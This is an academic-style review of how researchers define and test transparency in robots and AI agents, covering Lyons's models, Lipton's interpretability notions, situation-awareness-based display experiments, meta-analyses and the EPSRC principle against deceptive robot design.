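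When an agent is built on a language model, its stated confidence may simply be more generated text. A flight-booking agent can write "95% sure" whether or not anything in its workings corresponds to 95%, so the figure means little until someone has compared many such statements with what happened. The comparison also has to use the outcome the customer cares about. If a booking takes 20 steps and the agent has an independent 98% chance of getting each one right, it will get the whole booking right only about 67% of the time. Its reports would be perfectly calibrated if it gave 98% at each step, but they would mislead a customer who took that figure as the chance of being booked on the right flight.

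For many tasks, it is also hard to tell whether the agent succeeded. A nurse can see whether a delivery arrived, but someone who asks an agent to summarise a long contract may never discover that it left out a clause. Calibration can only be measured on tasks whose results somebody checks. If those are mostly easy tasks, the measurement will make the agent look more reliable than it is on the rest.

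## Is an agent transparent if it shows the basis of its analysis?

Even a well-calibrated confidence figure can become wrong without warning if the data behind it is compromised. Lyons imagines a robot that locates possible emergency zones by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. Its operator then learns that someone has compromised the ground sensors. If the operator knows that the robot uses them, they can take over more of the navigation by hand. Otherwise they have no reason to change anything.

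Lyons calls this knowledge the robot's analytical model, meaning "the underlying analytical principles used by the robot to make decisions". An alert about unexpected behaviour might not help here, because the robot may detect nothing unusual. The robot's past success rate wouldn't help either, because it achieved that rate with working sensors.

The operator may need to know more than which sources the robot uses. Suppose it treats the two sources as independent and combines them by Bayes' rule:

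odds of an emergency = prior odds × L(satellite) × L(ground)

For each source, L is how many times likelier its reading is if there is an emergency than if there isn't. If the prior odds of an emergency are 1 to 9, a district where L is 3 for the satellite and 12 for the ground sensors has odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. A second district, where the values are 24 and 1.5, also comes to 80%. Without the ground sensors, the first estimate falls to 25% and the second only to 73%. An operator who knows only that the robot combines two sources can't tell which estimate to discard. Lyons's wording doesn't specify whether the robot must also convey how much weight each source carries.

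### Lyons's six models

Lyons thought that researchers had limited transparency to explanations of a robot's behaviour, and that this definition was too narrow to account for how well people and robots work together. He proposed six "models", each a body of information for the robot to convey. Four concern the robot and its view of the world, and two concern the person working with it. The hospital examples below are invented.

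| Model | What the robot conveys | Hospital delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Why people built it and how it treats people in general | It carries supplies and always gives way to patients |
| Task | Its goal, progress, abilities and errors | It is taking medication to the ward and has two corridors to go |
| Analytical | The principles by which it decides | It picks routes using a floor plan, laser readings and lift queues |
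| Environment | Conditions around it and the limits they impose | The floor ahead is wet, so it will drive slowly |
| Teamwork | Who does what, and how much autonomy it has | It brings the medication and the nurse unloads it |
| Human state | The person's workload, emotions and physical condition | The nurse seems busy, so it will wait by the desk |

Lyons puts reasons for odd behaviour and warnings about reliability mainly under the task model, so the analytical model covers how the robot makes its decisions.

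The human state model is the most debatable. Lyons discusses cars that take control when they detect a tired driver, and a driver in such a car would want to know that it had judged them unfit to drive. But a delivery robot that doesn't monitor nurses' moods has nothing to convey about them. It would score lower on transparency although it hides nothing, and the manufacturer could raise its score by making it monitor the nurses.

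Lyons offers a framework but no experiment, and no measure of how much of each model a robot must convey. His conclusion lists three existing senses of transparency. He discusses studies of two, unexpected behaviour and reliability, but cites none for the other, "attempts to define the analytic underpinnings of a system". Theodorou and colleagues later gave a list that closely matches his but has no heading for this sense.

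Later restatements made the idea less clear. *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context* (Lyons and Havig, 2014) describes it as the robot's "decision logic", which people need most when the robot does something unexpected. A robot that turns up at location C instead of location A, for example, should report when and why its mission changed. This is very close to explaining unexpected behaviour. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) includes both the rationale for the robot's behaviour or recommendations and an understanding of its programming. A robot could convey its general principles without giving the reason for a particular turn, and an engineer could read its code without learning what its sensors had detected that day. Conveying everything is risky, since Lyons and Havig warn that too much or irrelevant information can increase people's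 uncertainty.

### When pilots know more than the planner

A report prepared for Lyons comes close to testing his example. Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, asked 12 airline pilots to choose where to divert a flight, using options from NASA's Emergency Landing Planner. Each pilot worked through six scenarios, two under each of three conditions:

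- airport, runway and weather information, with no assessment from the planner
- the same information plus the planner's estimate of the chance of landing successfully at the first attempt
- all of this plus the planner's reasons, for example that the crosswind was too strong for a safe landing

In three of the scenarios, the pilot knew something that the planner did not, such as that a passenger was ill.

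Pilots trusted the planner more when they saw its reasons than when they saw no assessment, and all 12 preferred having the reasons. But the reasons always came with a risk estimate, and the study did not establish that adding them raised trust more than the estimate alone did.

The researchers also compared the pilots' rankings of the options with the planner's. With the estimate alone, the correlation was 0.78 when both had the same information and 0.16 when the pilot knew more. This is roughly the right pattern, since pilots should depart from the planner when it lacks an important fact. With reasons added, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.42. Ho and colleagues suspected that the reasons had been too convincing, so pilots agreed with the planner when they should not have. But the study had only 12 pilots, and the differences between conditions when pilots knew more could easily have been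 due to chance. The study also had no independent standard for the best choice, because the "expert" ranking pooled the pilots' own answers.

The study doesn't quite test Lyons's idea, because the training material told every pilot that the planner had no information about passengers or an airport's resources. The pilots therefore already had the kind of knowledge that matters in the satellite example. The study varied whether they saw reasons for each assessment. A true statement about crosswinds may persuade pilots without reminding them that the planner has left out the sick passenger.

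### Three tests from machine learning

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives sharper definitions for machine-learning models, which are trained programs that turn inputs into outputs. He separates transparency, meaning an understanding of how a model works, from explanations produced after the fact. He describes three notions of it:

- **Simulatability:** a person can work through every calculation behind an output in a reasonable time.
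- **Decomposability:** every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the learning algorithm, for instance well enough to prove that training will reach a unique solution.

To compare them, suppose that the hospital robot uses a small decision tree, a set of branching questions, when it meets an obstacle:

1. Is the path blocked? If not, drive on.
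2. If it is, has the robot waited 40 seconds? If not, keep waiting.
3. If it has, is there a gap at least 90 centimetres wide? If so, go round. If not, turn back.

A neural network could do the same job. It might take 200 laser distances, pass them through two layers of 64 units each, and produce a score for each of the four actions.

A person can simulate the tree in a few seconds, but the network needs about 17,000 multiplications for one decision. Doing them by hand at five seconds each would take nearly 24 hours without a break, and this network is tiny by modern standards.

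The difference is partly one of size. A full tree 20 questions deep contains more than a million questions, but each decision uses only 20. A person could follow one decision but not hold the whole tree in mind. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may come in two kinds, one based on the model's size and the other on the work needed to produce one output. He argues that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* likewise questions whether logical rules keep their usual advantage when there are 100,000 of them.

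Simulatability is also the easiest of the three to define operationally. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes the test as whether a person can reproduce a model's output within a reasonable error and time. But studies have no standard procedure for measuring this. That study counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, while an earlier one measured how far people's estimates were from the true output. A person who is always slightly wrong might do well on the second measure and badly on a strict version of the first.

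The tree also appears decomposable, since each question is in plain words. The network's laser distances have a clear meaning, but a weight of 0.37 between two of its inner units has no obvious one. Some recent research tries to find meaning inside such networks. But if the tree relies on a separate neural network to decide from camera images whether the path is blocked, its first question only labels an opaque calculation in plain words. Lipton warns that even simple parts can mislead. In a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes factors such as old age.

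Whether a decision tree is algorithmically transparent is less clear. A tree that an engineer wrote by hand has no learning algorithm to understand. The usual way to train a tree is to pick the question that best sorts the examples, then repeat the process within each branch. This method is easy to follow, but it does not guarantee the best tree, and changing a few examples can produce a very different one. Lipton wrote in 2016 that researchers did not understand why the training methods for neural networks worked and could not guarantee that they would work on new problems.

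Later authors have changed what this third term means. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), it covers models whose mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. The robot's network would meet that definition if its manufacturer published the weights, but it fails Lipton's. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats any simulatable model as also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This doesn't follow from Lipton's definitions, because a person can simulate a three-question tree whose inputs are called x1, x2 and x3 without knowing what the inputs mean or how the tree was trained.

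Lipton's tests and Lyons's example can also give opposite answers. A rescue robot could run on a huge neural network that fails all three tests, yet its operator could still know that the robot depends on ground sensors. An operator could also work through every branch of a decision tree and never learn where the data came from. Lipton's tests apply to the model, while Lyons is concerned with what a person knows about the whole robot. Lipton also sets aside reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting. If an agent makes thousands of decisions in a row, someone who can simulate one of them can't necessarily predict where the agent will end up.

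### What office workers remembered

Theodorou and colleagues raise the practical objection that people without technical training neither understand nor retain information about inputs such as sensors. They cite *How it Works* (Tullio, Dey and colleagues, 2007), which they date to 2009. In this six-week study, screens outside four managers' offices showed how open each manager was to interruption, on a scale from red to green. Software estimated this from signals such as typing, sound and nearby wireless networks. The researchers repeatedly interviewed eight of the managers' staff about how they thought the system worked. Half saw only the colour, and the other half also saw up to three features that contributed most to the estimate.

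People who learned about a new sensor from the screen nearly always stopped mentioning it by the following week, except for audio. The group that saw the features did not end up with significantly more accurate beliefs about the sensors than the other group, but with eight people the study could have detected only a very large difference.

The workers did come to understand some of how the system worked. Their beliefs about the sensors became more accurate over time, mainly because they dropped wrong guesses. Some also worked out basic machine-learning ideas for themselves. One described the software as "like a tree…if 'yes' then this, if 'no' then this", and more than half described it as using patterns or averages from past data. Tullio and colleagues suspected that the on-screen information was "at too low a level", since it named features without showing how the software combined them.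 One worker who saw the features believed throughout that the manager was setting the colour by hand, and took the features to be the manager's justification.

So the objection is stronger against lists of sensors than against general principles. However, Lyons's own example depends on the operator remembering a sensor. The office system had a similar weakness, because it could not detect whether a manager was in the room and sometimes showed an absent one as available. Someone who remembered this would know when to ignore a green screen.

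The screens also simplified the software's reasoning by leaving out features that the researchers found unimportant or hard to interpret. For one manager, the full model was 98.2% accurate, but the displayed features gave only 86.5% accuracy. A display that is easy to understand may show only part of the basis for a decision.

### Can training fill the gap?

Lyons does not mention the office study, but he replies to this kind of objection by arguing that training can be crucial to understanding a robot's analytical model. He also warns against relying on studies in which novices use a robot briefly. The office workers had six weeks with the software, but nobody taught them how it reached its estimates. When Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues taught people how a music recommender was structured, they quickly formed sound mental models of its reasoning.

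A music recommender is a fairly easy case. Ho and colleagues argue that training has "limited efficacy for complex systems" because initial and refresher courses take time and effort. They cite flight management systems, the computers that help guide airliners. Pilots train extensively on these systems and still ask, "What is it doing now?"

Training can also go out of date. Tullio and colleagues stopped their software from learning during the study so that they could compare people's beliefs with a fixed system. If a manufacturer changes how a delivery robot weighs its sensor data, nurses trained before the change will be wrong about how the robot works, even if they remember their course perfectly. The hospital also can't train every visitor who meets the robot in a corridor.

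## Is transparency a quality of the display that lets an operator follow the agent?

Nurses would have less to remember from training if the robot's screen showed them what they needed while it worked. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, builds on this idea by defining transparency as "the descriptive quality of an interface" that lets an operator comprehend an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning.

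Under this definition, transparency belongs to the display, so a robot with published code and a blank screen would not be transparent. A robot running software that nobody outside the manufacturer has seen could be, if its screen showed the operator enough to follow the robot.

The definition also makes transparency depend on who is reading the display. A screen that an experienced operator understands at a glance may mean little to a nurse on a first shift, so it would be more transparent to the operator. The definition sets no requirement for what bystanders can see.

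### The theories behind the model

Chen and colleagues start from situation awareness, which Endsley described in 1995 as having three levels. A person perceives what is present, understands what it means and predicts what will happen next. Bhaskara relays Endsley's example of a military pilot who sees three enemy aircraft close together, infers their goal from their position, and judges how likely they are to attack. Each level depends on the one before it, since a pilot who misses an aircraft can't understand what it is doing or predict what it will do.

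An operator has to be aware of the agent as well as the surroundings. Chen and colleagues describe what there is to know about the agent using the belief-desire-intention account, which Rao and Georgeff set out in 1995. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, desires are the goals it might pursue, and intentions are the goals it has committed to. The agent updates its beliefs, selects a goal and carries out a plan. The hospital robot, for example, might have a belief that a trolley is blocking the corridor, desires to deliver medication and keep its battery charged, and an intention to finish the delivery first.

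The model's account of trust comes from Lee and See, who wrote that trust in automation develops from the automation's purpose, process and performance. Purpose is what the designers built it for, process is how it works and whether that suits the task, and performance is how well it does, now and in the past. Chen and colleagues apply this to an unmanned vehicle that looks for threats along a route. The operator should know that the vehicle is currently doing this job, whether it identifies threats or only monitors an area, and in which terrain it tends to be unreliable. Lee later proposed that displays show the automation's purpose, process and performance, along with their history, in a simplified form that doesn't overwhelm the operator.

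### What the display has to show

Chen and colleagues derived the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model from these sources. It sorts the information on a display into three levels, which correspond to Endsley's. The robot's messages below are invented.

| Level | What the display shows | What it supports | On the delivery robot's screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | Perception | "Medication for Ward 4. Stopped. Plan: go round." |
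| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considers | Comprehension | "Trolley in the way. Gap on the left is wide enough." |
| 3 | Projected outcomes, chance of success and uncertainty | Projection | "Arriving 10:17, give or take 3 minutes." |

Unlike Endsley's levels, these levels do not have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator under time pressure may need only the agent's proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasoning. Bhaskara noted that nobody had tested this as of 2017.

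The model covers much of what the earlier definitions require, including reasons for behaviour and error rates, but its levels overlap. Chen and colleagues list the agent's past performance under both level 2 and level 3, and they put the agent's planning process under level 1 but its reasoning process under level 2. Two designers could assign the same screen to different levels, which is awkward for researchers who use the levels to rank displays.

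Chen and colleagues would judge a transparent display by whether operators accept more of the agent's right advice and reject more of its wrong advice. They do not expect such a display always to raise trust. They also expect a fuller display to increase workload, since it gives the operator more to read. An agent that calculates the chance of success could offset part of this increase, because the operator would not have to do the calculation.

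Uncertainty is hard to display because people are poor at judging probabilities. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, while the same rise written as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks fivefold. They suggest using ranges and graphics instead of bare probabilities, though they admit the research is far from clear.

They also advise military designers to state the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, citing evidence that people take bigger risks when a choice is framed as a loss. But an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure are the same information, so the choice of wording influences the operator's decision without helping the operator understand more.

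### Does a fuller display improve decisions?

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues obtained some of the best results for the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Their participants directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative, and the participant chose between them. In three out of eight missions, outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent, made the recommendation wrong.

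Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. One showed only the plans. Another added the agent's reasoning, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage. The most detailed display also listed the agent's uncertainties, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

Bhaskara reports that adding the agent's reasoning to its plans raised the rate at which participants correctly accepted its advice by 11 percentage points, to 87%, and that adding uncertainty raised it only to 89%. Bhaskara concludes that reasoning alone was enough to improve this measure. But a warning about uncertainty should matter most when the advice is wrong. Participants correctly rejected wrong advice 55% of the time when shown only the plans, 67% with reasoning added, and 81% with both reasoning and uncertainty added.

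These rates imply that participants followed the agent in about two-thirds of missions whichever display they had (64%, 67% and 63%). With the fuller displays, they were better at choosing when to follow it, so their share of correct decisions rose from 68% to 80% and then to 86%. Participants who saw only the plans did little better than someone who always followed the agent, who would have been right 62.5% of the time.

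Signal detection theory puts the improvement in a single number:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of right advice that people accept, F is the share of wrong advice that they accept, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that people can't tell good advice from bad. In Mercado's experiment, d′ was roughly 0.8 when the display showed only the plans, 1.6 when it added reasoning and 2.1 when it also added uncertainty, based on group averages. Even so, these results contrast sharply with the 2024 experiment on uncrewed vehicles, where a fuller display did not help students reject bad advice.

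Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time. But Bhaskara notes that the information supporting transparency was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. A real agent with a dirty sensor would display reasons based on faulty readings, and an operator who had learned to depend on those reasons might do worse than one who had never seen them.

Participants' trust also rose with the fuller displays, which Mercado and colleagues count as a benefit. But by Chen and colleagues' own argument, there is no general reason for a display to raise trust in an agent that is wrong three times in eight. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) defend higher trust in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* on the grounds that when an agent reveals its uncertainty, people may come to trust it to know its own limits. The participants'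 choices fit that explanation, but a higher trust score alone couldn't distinguish such trust from overtrust.

In a follow-up, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) had participants defend a base with a similar team of vehicles. Mercado's fullest display had combined the plan's projected success and the agent's uncertainty under level 3, but this study added them one at a time, starting with projected success. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that participants again performed best with the fullest display and without a higher workload, but took longer to respond. The simplest display already included reasoning, so the experiment couldn't test whether reasoning had helped.

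The follow-up's results differed from Mercado's in two ways. Trust in the agent's analysis of information rose, whereas Mercado's participants came to trust only its decisions more. In an early report of the follow-up, participants also gave the fullest display the lowest usability scores, although Bhaskara points out that this report didn't include full statistics. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues also cite an experiment by Helldin's group, in which information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets but slowed their decisions and raised their workload. Mercado's experiment may therefore have found no such drawbacks because of its particular task or interface.

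### Do operators understand the agent better?

The definition concerns comprehension, so an experiment that tests it should measure what people comprehend. Of the five studies in Bhaskara's 2017 review, only the one by Selkowitz and colleagues measured situation awareness.

Participants worked with a simulated robotic mule that carried supplies for an infantry squad. They watched for threats while keeping track of the mule on a screen of icons. When the mule met an obstacle, the simulation paused and they answered questions about its status, its reasoning and what would happen next. Each participant used four displays. The basic one showed information such as the mule's location, resources and current goal, and the others added in turn the main reason for its actions, its predictions and its uncertainty.

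People understood the mule's reasoning better with the display that included predictions than with the one that stopped at its motive. They could also better predict the mule's actions with it than with either simpler display. Awareness of the mule's current status did not differ among the displays, and also showing uncertainty brought no further benefit. Differences between displays accounted for only about 6% of the variation in comprehension scores.

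These results support showing predictions, but they fit the model's levels poorly. The reasoning level is supposed to help people comprehend the agent, yet adding the mule's motive to the basic display did not significantly improve their understanding of its reasoning. This may be because the basic display, as Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe it, already included the strongest current influence on that reasoning, so the two displays differed too little to produce a detectable effect. People may also work backwards from predictions. For example, a forecast of heavy fuel use could help them see why the mule changed course.

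*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found that people with better situation awareness tended to perform moderately better. This association gives researchers a reason to measure awareness, but it doesn't guarantee that a display that improves awareness will also improve performance.

### When one more fact makes things worse

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, found that adding information can undo a benefit. In their first experiment, 60 people supervised a convoy of a crewed vehicle, a drone and a ground robot while watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from their commander. An agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, six of which were wrong. Participants could catch the wrong ones because messages from command told them when a hazard had cleared.

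Twenty people saw only the recommendation. Another twenty also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area. The remaining twenty saw the recommendation, the reason, and how long ago RoboLeader had received the information, such as one hour.

| Average per person | Recommendation only | With reason | With reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted (out of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
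| Right advice rejected (out of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct decisions (out of 18) | 14.10 | 15.70 | 14.70 |
| Trust score (12 to 84) | 58.55 | 54.40 | 61.60 |

Giving the reason cut wrong acceptances by about two-thirds, but adding the age of the report reversed most of that reduction. Correct decisions also fell, from 15.70 to 14.70, but the drop was not statistically significant. So there is stronger evidence that adding the report's age led people to accept more bad advice than that it made their decisions worse overall. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues later summarised the experiment as showing lower task performance, without mentioning that the drop was not significant.

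Ambiguity explains this pattern better than information overload does. Wright and colleagues proposed both explanations. They had predicted the pattern because they expected too much information to overload people, but workload ratings and eye-tracking measures did not differ significantly among the groups, and a single number adds little to read. The number is ambiguous because a six-hour-old report of fog might mean that the fog has gone or that it has lasted all morning.

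The trust scores also suggest that trust is a poor measure of a display. The people who saw only the reason wrongly accepted RoboLeader's advice least often, but they gave the lowest trust scores. Their caution was reasonable, because RoboLeader was right only two-thirds of the time. The display that showed the age of the report got the highest trust score, so a designer choosing by trust would have picked it.

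In the second experiment, participants could also see hazards on the alternative route. RoboLeader's reasons then had little effect on how often people accepted bad advice, and differences between individuals mattered more. When they had the agent's reasons, people who scored low on a questionnaire about complacency did better than high scorers. An explanation may help less when someone already has the facts to judge the advice.

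Predictions can also make performance worse. In a 2015 study by Wright's group, participants planned routes for a team of soldiers and a robot. Those who saw the agent's reasoning used less fuel than those who saw only the basic display. Adding predictions of resource use raised fuel consumption again, according to Bhaskara, although battery use did not show the same pattern.

### Letting the operator correct the agent

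In response to these findings, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues revised the model in 2018 so that an agent's goals, reasoning and predictions continually affect one another. They imagine an autonomous vehicle that has to visit a tree and then a sign. On the way to the sign it gets stuck in a mud puddle, which it had not predicted, so it replans. Its new goal is to get out of the mud, which changes its reasoning and predictions, and a display that still showed the route to the sign would be out of date.

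The revision also makes transparency two-way. The agent displays its understanding of the operator's tasks and the tasks they share, and the operator can correct any part of the agent's goals, reasoning or predictions. For example, an operator could tell the agent to ignore a constraint after learning from an intelligence report that it no longer matters. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues hope this exchange will also prevent overload, because operators could specify what they need to know.

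Two-way communication would probably be useful, but it combines transparency with control. A hospital robot could show a nurse exactly why it was waiting without taking orders from the nurse, and not taking orders wouldn't obviously make its display less transparent. Under the revision, monitoring people also makes an agent more transparent, as it does in Lyons's human state model. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues review experiments that tested displays from agent to human, and leave testing a two-way display to future work.

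### One label, several meanings

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues conclude that the model is effective for building shared understanding and calibrating trust. Bhaskara reviewed largely the same experiments and found that the results "have not been clear-cut" about how much information to show or which kind. Showing the agent's reasoning usually improved performance, but adding more information did not reliably improve it further, and the findings on trust and usability were inconsistent.

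Part of the disagreement comes from what each experiment added to the screen. Bhaskara sorted the displays into low, medium, high and very high transparency:

| Experiment | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Plans | Adds reasoning | Adds uncertainty | None |
| Stowers and colleagues | None | Plans and reasoning | Adds projected success | Adds uncertainty |
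| Selkowitz and colleagues | Status and resources | Adds reasoning | Adds predicted outcomes | Adds uncertainty |
| Wright and colleagues | Recommendation | Adds reason | Adds age of report | None |
| Wright's group, 2015 | Coloured routes | Adds reasoning | Adds predicted resource use | None |

"High transparency" can therefore mean a warning about fog, a forecast of fuel use or the age of a report, so an average across that column would not describe the effect of any one of them. "Reasoning" also covers more than one kind of information. Haag (2024), in *Meta-Analysis*, separates explanations of why a system reached its result from explanations of why it did not reach the one the user expected. An operator who thinks the convoy should stay on its original road may need the second kind.

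The other difficulty is that each higher level keeps everything below it and adds more. If people do worse with the fullest display, the new content may have misled them, or there may have been too much on the screen. If they do no better, the new content may be useless, or the earlier additions may have left little room for improvement. In Mercado's experiment, for instance, correct acceptance was already 87% without uncertainty information.

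The five studies are also not fully independent. Jessie Chen, the lead author of the SAT model, is an author of all of them, and several share simulators or interfaces. Agreement among the results would be more convincing if they came from separate groups.

### What happens when researchers pool the results?

In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi (2023) statistically combined results from experiments on transparency. The search found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance. Rajabiyazdi grouped comparisons by how many types of information the fuller display added, so that studies adding one type were not averaged with studies adding four. One analysis pooled ten studies, and Rajabiyazdi writes in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* that it does not support the conclusion that transparency improves task performance on average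 in comparable studies.

The method allows the true effect to vary from study to study. For each study it calculates an effect size, d, which is the difference in performance between the two displays divided by the spread of individual scores. It then takes a weighted average:

average effect = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / (vᵢ + τ²)

Here vᵢ is the sampling variance of study i, meaning the uncertainty due to its limited sample, and τ² is the variance of the true effects across studies. In an invented example, ten studies have an average effect of 0.3, each has a sampling variance of 0.1, and τ² is 0.16. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about −0.02 to 0.62, so a modest benefit is likely but no benefit remains possible. The prediction interval, which estimates the effect in a new setting, runs from about −0.7 to 1.3. This wider range matters more to a hospital choosing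 a display, and it includes both serious harm and a large benefit.

The analysis did not show an average benefit, but with only ten studies it could have missed one. Rajabiyazdi also lists limitations, including incomplete reporting in the original papers and no assessment yet of study quality or publication bias. If researchers are more likely to publish results for successful displays, the true average would be lower than the published one. The analysis covered task performance, and Rajabiyazdi had not yet pooled the results for trust, workload or situation awareness.

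Rajabiyazdi's own experiment was also discouraging. In it, 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic components with help from a machine-learning aid. The aid presented its rationale as a graph of feature weights, as decision rules or as both. The results gave no evidence that presenting a rationale improved reliance, trust, performance or workload.

*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023), a larger analysis from the same year, covered 81 studies by Rajabiyazdi's count. Rajabiyazdi describes its statistical claims as partial and notes that it does not specify its basis for comparing studies. This omission matters because including more studies makes an average more precise without making the displays more alike.

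Recent experiments have larger samples. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports two, with 208 and 163 participants. As the title indicates, people's use of a forecasting aid depended on its transparency, how often it was wrong, and what kind of errors it made.

Larger samples alone won't separate the effect of a level from the effect of having more to read. A better experiment would show everyone the agent's plan and add every combination of reasoning, projected outcomes and uncertainty, including none, for a total of eight displays. Harmless facts would pad the shorter displays so that all eight took about as long to read. The experiment would also ask participants what the agent was doing and why, because under Chen and colleagues' definition a display that people can't understand is not transparent, however many levels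 it contains.

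## Is transparency a mechanism that exposes decision making at all times?

Research on displays is mostly about how well people perform with a machine, but another line of thinking about transparency began with ethics. In September 2010, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder of British research, held a retreat on robotics with its counterpart for the arts and humanities. Attendees drafted five rules for people who design, sell and use robots, which Boden, Bryson and colleagues formally published in *Principles of robotics* (2017). Principle 4 forbids designing robots in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users, and adds that "instead their machine nature should be transparent".

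Principle 4 was written with companion robot toys in mind. Once an owner became attached to one, the manufacturer could claim that the toy has needs and charge for meeting them. The principle allows a robot to give an impression of intelligence if anyone who owns or meets it can "lift the curtain" and find out what it really is. A second version, for the general public, omits the word "transparent" and warns only against exploiting people with an illusion of emotions and intent.

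On this reading, a system is transparent if it does not deceive people about being a machine, and some laws now require systems to disclose that they are machines. The hospital delivery robot would easily meet this definition because it is obviously a machine, but the nurse and the visitor would still not know why it stopped for forty seconds.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) consider the rule a step in the right direction, but point out that researchers also disagree about what counts as deception. Collins (2017), in *Vulnerable users*, questions whether the rule is correct about the nature of robots. Schafer and Edwards (2017), in *I spy, with my little sensor*, note that robots can mislead people in other ways, sometimes unintentionally. For instance, painted-on eyes might make a visitor think the delivery robot can see them.

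Theodorou and colleagues point out that Principle 4 doesn't specify how people should learn about a robot's machine nature, so an online manual might satisfy it. Users would then have to find, read and understand the manual, which some could not do. This reading is plausible because the drafters wondered whether a barcode or a public register of robots' functions would be enough. Bryson helped draft the rule and is also one of the three researchers who proposed a stricter definition.

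### What a user should be able to ask

Theodorou and colleagues consider a robot transparent to inspection if its user can request accurate interpretations of its capabilities, goals, progress, sensory inputs and reliability, as well as reports of unexpected events. The robot must present this information in a form people can understand. The mechanism that provides it should be part of the robot's intelligence and work in real time.

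This is close to an operational definition, because anyone can give a robot the six requests and check its answers. The answers below are invented examples of what the delivery robot might say during its stop.

| Request | The robot's answer | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | "I can pass through gaps of 90 cm or more" | Try gaps of different widths |
| Goals | "Take medication to Ward 4" | Look at the pharmacy's order |
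| Progress | "Two corridors to go" | Look at where the robot is |
| Sensory inputs | "Object 1.2 m ahead" | Measure the distance |
| Reliability | "94 of the last 100 deliveries here were on time" | Consult the ward's records |
| Unexpected events | "Path blocked for 25 seconds" | Watch a recording of the corridor |

The list covers reliability and unexpected behaviour, but none of its six requests is for the reason behind a decision, even though Theodorou and colleagues describe transparency as a mechanism that exposes decision making. The robot could give every answer in the table without revealing that it always waits forty seconds before looking for a way round. The omission is probably unintended, since Theodorou and colleagues want developers to be able to see why an agent selects an action.

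The timing is also ambiguous. Theodorou and colleagues called for an "always-on" mechanism in their 2016 workshop paper, but an "always-available" one in the 2017 journal version. An always-on screen can reach a visitor who doesn't know that the robot answers questions. If the information is available only on request, the user has to know to ask, which is similar to the complaint about manuals. Asking a robot is easier than finding its manual, but a confused patient may do neither, and Principle 4 is meant to protect vulnerable people.

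### From honesty to constant inspection

The journal version gives the clearer argument for the definition, because the workshop paper prints its passage on reliability again under the heading on unexpected behaviour. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The definitions based on reliability and unexpected behaviour deal only with exceptional circumstances.
2. The duty not to deceive is general, so transparency should be a general characteristic of the agent.
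3. A fully transparent agent therefore needs a built-in mechanism that provides information about its operation in real time.
4. Developers could use the same mechanism to find and fix faults.

The claim about exceptional circumstances is true of Kim and Hinds's robot, which spoke only when it detected something abnormal, but not of reliability, which a robot can report when nothing unusual is happening. Theodorou and colleagues want people who oversee military robots to have constant access to reliability figures. They don't discuss Chen and colleagues' definition, which covers displays that run during normal operation.

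They need only the weaker claim that people cannot learn from an alert or a success rate what a robot is doing when it is working correctly. Wortham and Theodorou (2017), in *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility*, cite an example from Kim and Hinds's work. Nurses at an American community hospital kept asking whether a robot was supposed to behave as it did or whether they had done something wrong. Some mistook its correct behaviour for errors. An alert would not have helped them, because there was no fault to report.

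The appeal to non-deception is weaker. A machine can avoid deceiving people about its nature without explaining how it works, as a washing machine does. To justify constant disclosure, the argument must also assume that people who receive no information will form false beliefs about the robot. Even then, Principle 4 concerns what a robot is, and its commentary asks that people be able to find out what a robot is and "perhaps" what it was made to do. Theodorou and colleagues go well beyond this when they conclude that the principle requires access to a robot's "ordinary decision-making".

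A manual is always available, but it can't include the robot's current position or the obstacle in front of it. The case for real-time information therefore doesn't depend on Principle 4.

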